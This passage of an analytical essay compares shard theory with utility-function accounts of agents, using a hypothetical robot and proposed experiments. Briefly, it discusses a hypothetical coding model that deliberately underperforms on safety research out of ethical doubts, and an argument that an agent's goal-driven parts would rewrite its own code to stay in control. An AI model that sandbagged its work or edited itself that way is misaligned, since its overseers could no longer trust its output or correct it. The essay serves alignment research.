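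This looks like an aversion to harm that is active when someone asks an ethical question and inactive during a hacking challenge, but a model can consistently call an action harmful and still take it. Suppose the model assigns a value of 5 to solving the challenge and −2 to harming a stranger. Attacking then has a net value of 3, so the model will attack, and it will also be telling the truth when it calls the attack harmful. Being told that the target is real might change the expected value of the harm from −0.2 to −2, which isn't enough to change the choice. The model may also not have believed what it was told.

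Researchers could learn more by offering the model a second, equally promising way to solve the challenge that hurts nobody. The model should choose it every time if harm counts against an option at all during the challenge, but should have no particular reason to if its aversion to harm is inactive. Even indifference to harm during a challenge, however, would fit a utility function in which harm matters only outside challenges. Behaviour alone cannot rule out every utility function that depends on context, so the remaining option is to intervene on the network.

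### Switching off one influence

Suppose researchers find a part of the household robot's network that seems to act as its book shard. It is highly active in the study and hardly active in the kitchen. If they disable it, only the robot's choices in the study should change, on the shard account.

Testing the robot in each room with the door shut wouldn't distinguish it from the scoring robot with a separate utility for each item in each room. If the researchers removed the scoring robot's score of 2.7 for a book in the study, it would also choose differently in the study but as before in the kitchen. The two robots differ when a choice in one room leads to an outcome in the other, so the researchers should open the kitchen door and give the robot time to reach the study.

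| Robot | In the study, door shut | In the kitchen, door open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring robot, intact | takes the book | goes to the study for the book |
| Scoring robot, book score for the study removed | takes the juice | takes the juice |
| Shard robot, intact | takes the book | takes the juice |
| Shard robot, book shard disabled | takes the juice | takes the juice |

The scoring robot uses its score for a book in the study whenever it considers going there, so removing the score changes what it does in the kitchen. The shard robot makes the same choice in the kitchen with or without its book shard. But if thinking about the study were enough to activate the shard, removing it could change that choice too. The researchers therefore have to measure where the influence is active before they disable it, and use those measurements to predict which choices will change.

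A proper test of the two accounts has to remove the motive and leave perception intact. Mini and colleagues came closest when they subtracted the cheese numbers, but this may have stopped the network from detecting cheese, and a network that can't detect cheese won't go to it on either account. Researchers could check that later parts of the network still carry the cheese's location. They should also disable other parts of the same size, in case any damage has the same effect. If the network's behavior doesn't change, they may simply have missed a backup, since Mini and colleagues found signs of cheese-tracking outside their 11 channels.

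In the invented coding model, researchers would look for the part that connects its ethical doubts to its poor work. Suppose disabling that part raised the 10% to 16% and didn't change the results on capabilities research. Both accounts could explain this, because a utility function with a term for doubtful research also predicts it. A more informative test would interrupt the model during ordinary coding work and let it choose its next assignment from a list that includes the safety task. If the model scores outcomes, its doubts should already count against that task, and disabling the part should make the model choose the task more often. If the part affects the model only once safety work has begun, and reading the list doesn't activate it, disabling it shouldn't change which assignments the model chooses.

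## Are the two accounts rivals, or descriptions at different levels?

Someone who says the household robot has a utility function may mean only that some utility function fits its choices, or that the robot computes a utility function and acts on it. Finding shards in the robot's network could count against the second claim but not the first. People who have written about both accounts disagree about how they relate, partly because they have different claims in mind.

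### Four views

Udell thinks shards are what utility functions look like in an agent with limited resources, and has called them "factored utility functions". Nobody can store a ranking of all possible worlds, but a sum with one term per feature is far shorter than a list of every combination of features. In Udell's picture, each shard supplies a term for something the agent has learned to recognize through its senses, such as lollipops or human flourishing. The sum loses some of the original ranking. For example, separate terms for a left shoe and a right shoe can't express that each shoe is worth having only with the other.

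Udell also thinks that a shard activates when the agent notices a relevant opportunity. This saves effort without making the agent's choices worse if a term is inactive only when it makes no difference, as when an agent choosing between two books ignores juice. But the robot's book shard is nearly inactive in the kitchen, even though a book is within reach. If the robot's true utilities are 2 for juice and 3 for a book, it makes a mistake whenever it takes the juice instead. Udell allows for such mistakes. He expects shards that negotiate perfectly to act much like a single maximizer of a blended utility function, but shards that negotiate less well might produce a drinker who alternates between bingeing and carefully avoiding bars.

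Turner replied that saying an agent ranks possible worlds assumes too much, since the coherence theorems don't specify what counts as an outcome. He thinks of utility as a measure that an agent makes for itself to settle trade-offs, such as ice cream against diamonds when both are available. The agent doesn't have to maximize it everywhere. On this view, the robot's choice in the kitchen may not be a mistake, because there may be no overall ranking for it to violate.

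Giving the robot more time to think could help decide between these views. If its shards approximate one ranking, longer deliberation should make its choices in the kitchen and the study consistent with each other. If the choices remain inconsistent however long it thinks, Udell's hidden ranking does not help explain them.

Pope doubts that utility functions are the right kind of mathematics for values, partly because of the energy functions that networks minimize. He has written that such a function may be the closest anyone will get to a fixed utility function for a realistic network, and that even this would keep changing if the network kept learning. He also pointed out on AXRP that people don't want to maximize their brains' internal scores. For example, few would accept brain surgery that left them convinced everything in the world was going well.

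The surgery example shows that an internal score isn't automatically what an agent wants to maximize. It doesn't count against a utility function over events in the world, since someone who cares about those events has reason to refuse the surgery. Pope's point about learning is harder to answer. A function over histories can describe an agent that learns, but a short function fitted now may be wrong a month later.

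In a 2025 discussion with Byrnes, one participant argued the opposite view, that capable AIs will really think in utility-maximizing ways, even if their thinking is at first too messy for anyone to tell what they are maximizing. The utility would depend on the world's entire history, not just its final state. The participant accepted that coherence arguments show only that an agent acts as if it had a utility function, and that a claim about how it thinks requires a further step, which they had not seen anyone explain well.

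The participant argued that an agent with a utility function and some other preference needs a way to choose when the two conflict, and that whatever way it uses can be written as a single, larger utility function. Byrnes agreed, but he thought this was why the term "utility function" implies nothing about behaviour until someone restricts it. The participant did have a restriction in mind, which was that an AI has to contain its utility function somehow, so training is more likely to produce a simple one. With that restriction, the view makes a prediction that could be wrong, because a network could resolve each conflict in a different way and never contain anything simple.

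### Marr's levels and Dennett's stances

Udell treats shards and utility as the same thing described in more or less detail. The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known account of how such descriptions fit together. As *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes it, the computational level concerns what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level how it solves it, and the implementational level how a physical system carries this out. For a cash register, the problem is adding prices. It might add one column of digits at a time and carry, using either gears or a chip.

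The 2025 paper applies the idea to networks that learn modular addition, arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers had disagreed about whether different networks learn the same solution. The paper traces much of this disagreement to comparisons that mixed up levels, and finds that networks with different circuits share a more abstract solution. Similarly, two robots could have different shards and still make the deliveries that maximize the same utility function. The function would be a computational description of both robots, and their shards would be two algorithms.

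However, a computational description has to be true of what the system does. If a cash register adds 10% to every bill on Tuesdays, calling the extra 10% a detail of the algorithm doesn't make it true that the register only adds prices. Similarly, if shards make the robot take juice in one room and a book in another, it isn't maximizing a strict ranking of items alone, at any level.

Marr's division also fits trained networks less neatly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. It also mentions that some researchers who model the mind with such networks think much of human behaviour may have no functional explanation. If they are right, some shards may not solve any problem that a utility function could describe, which would support Pope's view.

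Udell's view could draw on resource-rational analysis, which the same paper describes as applying optimization to thinking itself. Researchers have used it to work out how many more tokens, or pieces of words, a language model should generate before answering a question. Suppose a book is worth 1 more than juice to the robot. It should compare the two in the kitchen if doing so takes time and energy worth 0.5, but if the comparison takes 1.5, it does better to take the juice without thinking about books. Its habit would then be the best available policy for an agent with a fixed ranking and limited resources. Udell has not stated such a ranking for a real agent or measured the time and energy its thinking takes, and he would need to do both to show that this explanation applies to it.

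One can predict a chess computer's next move from the voltages in its circuits or the design of its program, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out which move would be good. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. He held that a system really has beliefs and desires if the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail.

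Dennett also addressed trivial cases, such as the claim that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilized world and believes that it is already there. This description tells us nothing new about the lectern. Shah's utility function, which rewards whatever the policy does, is the same kind of description. But if a short function correctly predicted the robot's choices in new rooms, the robot would have real goals by Dennett's standard, even if it had nothing inside but shards.

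For Dennett, then, describing the robot by its shards is like describing the chess computer by its program. A description of the mechanism and a description of the goals give different predictions when the system does something a rational agent with its supposed goals wouldn't do. If a bug makes the chess computer give away its queen, someone who has read the program can predict this, but not someone who only assumes that the computer wants to win. Context-bound shards would likewise make the robot do things that we could predict from its shards but not from its supposed goals.

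### Is a preference a choice or a cause?

Philosophers and economists have a similar dispute about human preferences. Behaviourists hold that a preference is only a disposition to choose, while mentalists hold that it is a state of mind that helps explain the choice.

*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) defends the behavioural reading. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation or careful calculation, and this reading lets decision theory cover all of these without deciding among them. Researchers have also applied the theory successfully to rats and pigeons, whose minds presumably work differently from ours. For the theory to apply, an agent only has to respond consistently to what it registers about its surroundings. An agent made of shards can do that, so on this reading shards are one possible cause of the choices that decision theory describes.

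Thoma's main argument is that the preferences in decision theory are too specific for each to plausibly be a separate attitude in the mind. We usually explain someone's behaviour by a simple desire, such as wanting some coffee. But these preferences concern outcomes such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one isn't late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. It is more likely that a few simpler attitudes produce all the detailed preferences, and researchers can try to infer those attitudes from the pattern. If so, a detailed utility function for the robot would be a record of its preferences, from which researchers could try to infer its shards.

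Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the mentalist reading. They compare preferences and beliefs to electrons, which scientists accept as real although they can't observe them directly. Dietrich and List also reject the radical view that economists should explain behaviour by processes in the brain. A shard theorist is already a mentalist about shards, so the two accounts conflict when someone claims that one overall ranking is real in the same sense and causes the agent's choices.

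Functionalism falls between the two readings. Lara Buchak's survey *Decision Theory* describes functionalists as holding that utility is psychologically real but consists at least partly in its role in an agent's preferences. A functionalist could say that the robot's whole collection of shards is its utility function, if together they play this role. This would reconcile the two accounts, but only if the shards' combined effect is like that of a single ranking. The robot's shards don't meet this condition if the ranking covers only juice and books.

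### What a representation theorem leaves out

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor any theorem like it can show, on its own, that an agent with coherent preferences has a utility function inside it. A cash machine isn't a human bank teller just because we can represent it as one who never gets tired.

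They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, meaning here his dispositions to act, stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain plan would do so, yet he still acts to keep her safe. A theorem that uses only his preferences would assign him the utilities he had before the blow, which no longer match his desires.

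A functionalist may object that this is impossible, because a desire that never affects what Holmes does isn't a desire. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection adds an assumption about how minds work, which the theorem doesn't supply. They also think the link between desire and action is looser than the objection requires. For example, many people know that cockroaches are harmless and would still rather leave the room than brush one off a desk.

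The philosopher Lyle Zynda had made a related point with numbers in 2000. Take an agent that gives state $i$ a probability $p_i$ and gives the outcome in that state a utility $u_i$. Replace each probability with $b_i = 9p_i + 1$, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. These don't follow the rules of probability, since two equally likely possibilities get 5.5 each, which adds up to 11, while certainty gets only 10. But suppose that the agent ranks its options by a different rule as well:

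$$\sum_i b_i u_i - \sum_i u_i = 9\sum_i p_i u_i.$$

The new score is always nine times the expected utility. In the earlier example, living on the boat had an expected utility of 110 and staying at home had 100, so under the new rule they score 990 and 900. An agent that computes expected utility and one that uses the new rule will therefore always make the same choices, and no one could tell from those choices which agent is which.

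The standard theorems also can't correctly represent an agent whose utilities depend on the state of the world, as Meacham and Weisberg mention. Suppose the robot thinks it is equally likely to spend tomorrow in the kitchen or the study, but cares twice as much about deliveries in the kitchen. When it stocks up today, it will make the same choices as a robot that cares equally about both rooms and thinks the kitchen has a probability of 2/3. A theorem that assumes fixed utilities will attribute the 2/3 probability to the first robot as well. A motivation that is stronger in the kitchen would therefore look like a false belief about where the robot will be.

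Using a theorem to describe a real mind requires an assumption that connects the two. Meacham and Weisberg argue that if the assumption is empirical, psychology gives us little reason to believe it, and if it isn't, the resulting view is uninteresting. Their evidence comes from people. Researchers studying a trained network are better placed because they can look for a number that behaves like a utility, change it and see what happens.

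### A hallway the robot has never seen

Claims that are hard to tell apart in familiar situations become easier to tell apart in a new one. Suppose a builder adds a hallway between the kitchen and the study. Both doors are open, so from the hallway the robot can see a carton of juice in the kitchen and a book in the study, but it has time to fetch only one. The kitchen is tiled and the study is carpeted, and the hallway could be either.

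For any deterministic policy, some utility function over whole histories fits it. We therefore can't predict what the robot will do just from knowing that it has such a function, and its having one is compatible with any shards that produce a deterministic policy.

A simple as-if utility over outcomes is riskier. Suppose an outcome consists of the item the robot gets, the room where it gets it, and the distance it walks. Juice in the kitchen is worth 1.8, a book in the study is worth 2.7, and each metre walked subtracts 0.1. The book is worth 0.9 more, so the robot should go to the study unless the study is more than 9 metres further away than the kitchen. The hallway's floor shouldn't affect its choice, because the floor isn't part of the outcome and the robot can already see where the items are.

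The shard robot may respond to the floor, since its past rewards for juice came on tiles and its past rewards for books on carpet. Suppose that in a tiled hallway its juice shard has an activation of 0.6 and its book shard 0.3, and that carpet reverses these. With the strengths of 2 and 3 from before, the pushes on tiles are 1.2 for juice and 0.9 for the book. On carpet they are 0.6 and 1.8. If each metre again subtracts 0.1, the robots choose as follows:

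| Robot | Tiled hallway | Carpeted hallway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring robot | study, unless it is over 9 m further | study, unless it is over 9 m further |
| Scoring robot, book score lowered by 0.5 | study, unless it is over 4 m further | study, unless it is over 4 m further |
| Shard robot | kitchen, unless the study is over 3 m nearer | study, unless it is over 12 m further |
| Shard robot, book shard weakened by 0.5 | kitchen, unless the study is over 4.5 m nearer | study, unless it is over 9 m further |

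Watching the robot with the doors shut wouldn't reveal the 9 metres, because it would never have to choose between juice in the kitchen and a book in the study. A fair test would measure the distance at which it switches in a tiled hallway, use that to predict the distance in a carpeted one, and then measure it there. If the prediction is off by more than chance variation, the simple utility function is wrong. Its defender could add the type of floor to the outcome, but the new function would make no prediction for a wooden floor until someone tested one.

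One result is not enough to refute the shard account. If changing the floor has no effect, the robot's shards may respond to the fridge and the desk instead. Researchers should therefore list in advance every feature that regularly accompanied the robot's past rewards, and test them all. If none of these features affects the robot's choice except by giving it information about the juice and the book, there is little reason left to claim that the robot's motives depend on context.

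Alternatively, seeing the two items might fully activate both shards on any floor. The pushes would then be 2 and 3, and the robot would go to the study unless it was over 10 metres further. A simple utility function would predict its choices in the hallway perfectly, so the two accounts would describe one agent at different levels, at least there. But the robot could still take the juice when it was shut in the kitchen, and the same utility function would then fail to predict its choice.

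These predictions concern only what the robot does. Someone who says the robot has a represented utility is also making a claim about how it decides, and the lowered scores in the table test that claim. If researchers find the number that represents the book's value and lower it by 0.5, the scoring robot's switching point moves by 5 metres on both floors. Weakening the book shard by 0.5 moves the shard robot's switching point by 1.5 metres on tiles and 3 metres on carpet, because the change matters only to the extent that the shard is active. If changing the supposed utility has no effect, or has different effects on different floors, the supposed utility isn't a fixed score that the robot uses to compare outcomes.

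A robot could also pass every test of the simple function without computing any scores. Suppose its trainers had drilled it in a thousand hallways until it always switched at 9 metres. They could then give it a heavy load that makes the penalty 0.2 per metre. A robot that calculates scores using the new penalty should switch at 4.5 metres straight away, while one acting from habit should keep switching at 9 metres until further training changes the habit.

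Asking the robot to explain itself would help less, because a robot that said "I prefer books" might only be describing what it had just done. Pope said on AXRP that ChatGPT is often completely wrong about how it thinks, although its answers are still evidence.

*Is strong coherence anti natural* uses "strong coherence" for systems whose decisions are well described as approximately maximizing one fixed utility function over states. It argues that humans and animals seem to have contextual values instead. The hallway can test for this difference, because one fixed function should describe a strongly coherent agent on both floors, whereas an agent with contextual values may need a different function for each. But if the description is only approximate, someone has to set the acceptable error beforehand. Otherwise a difference of 15 metres between the floors could count as a rough fit.

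### Shards with utility functions of their own

Some agents might fit both accounts. One critic complained that nothing they had read about shard theory ruled out treating shards as subagents, each with its own utility function and active only in some contexts. In their original account, Pope and Turner said that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a thermostat or a bacterium is. Ngo prefers to think of a hierarchy in which simple habits combine into larger parts that pursue goals more and more deliberately. The household robot might then have one part that plans how to get juice and another that plans how to get books, with the room determining which one controls its behavior.

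The participant who argued with Byrnes thought such an arrangement would be unstable. While one utility function is in control, it gives the agent a reason to rewrite its own code so that the function stays in control. Suppose the robot expects ten errands in each room, and its kitchen function counts cartons of juice delivered anywhere. The robot will deliver ten cartons if it leaves its code alone, and twenty if it rewrites the code so that the kitchen function always decides. The study function gives it the same reason to rewrite the code in favor of books. Which function takes over may depend on which room the robot is in when it first learns to edit its code.

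The argument fails if each function counts only what happens in its own room. The kitchen function then gives the robot ten points for ten cartons of juice in the kitchen and none for juice in the study. Such a robot has no reason to rewrite itself. We can also add its two functions to get a utility function that gives 1 for juice in the kitchen and 1 for a book in the study. The robot's choices on its errands maximize this sum, although no part of the robot computes it.

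One way to distinguish the two cases is to offer the robot, while it is in the kitchen, a button that makes it deliver juice in the study as well. If its kitchen function counts juice everywhere, it should press the button. If the function counts only juice in the kitchen, it should be indifferent, and even a small drawback to pressing the button should be enough to stop it. So whether parts with goals tend to merge into a single maximizer depends on how widely each part's goal applies, which the word "shard" does not specify.

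In the hallway, two local functions might both be inactive or might conflict, so the robot would need another way to choose. Udell suggests that shards may look for a common policy that satisfies each shard in the situations where that shard is active, much as people look for a moral theory that agrees with their intuitions about particular cases. This leaves open what the policy requires elsewhere. For example, "bring what people use in this room" and "bring juice on tiles and books on carpet" both work in the kitchen and the study, but in a tiled hallway where someone is sitting with reading glasses on, the first would probably favour the book and the second the juice.

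Another writer influenced by shard theory proposed that minds form goals by interpreting their habits in this way. Someone camping in a forest may become alert at a crunching sound without knowing why. If they realize that being alert protects them from an ambush, they can adopt avoiding ambushes as a goal and also watch for movement in the grass, or avoid camping near a noisy waterfall. The goal applies in situations that would never have triggered the habit. The writer thinks people repeat this process until they have something close to a single utility function over everything their shards favour.

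Turner doubted that reflection would go that far. Even if it did, the shards might not determine which utility function the agent ended up with. For example, a person terrified of spiders could conclude that they dislike spiders and keep away from them, or conclude that the fear is an unwanted reflex and find a therapist to help them lose it.
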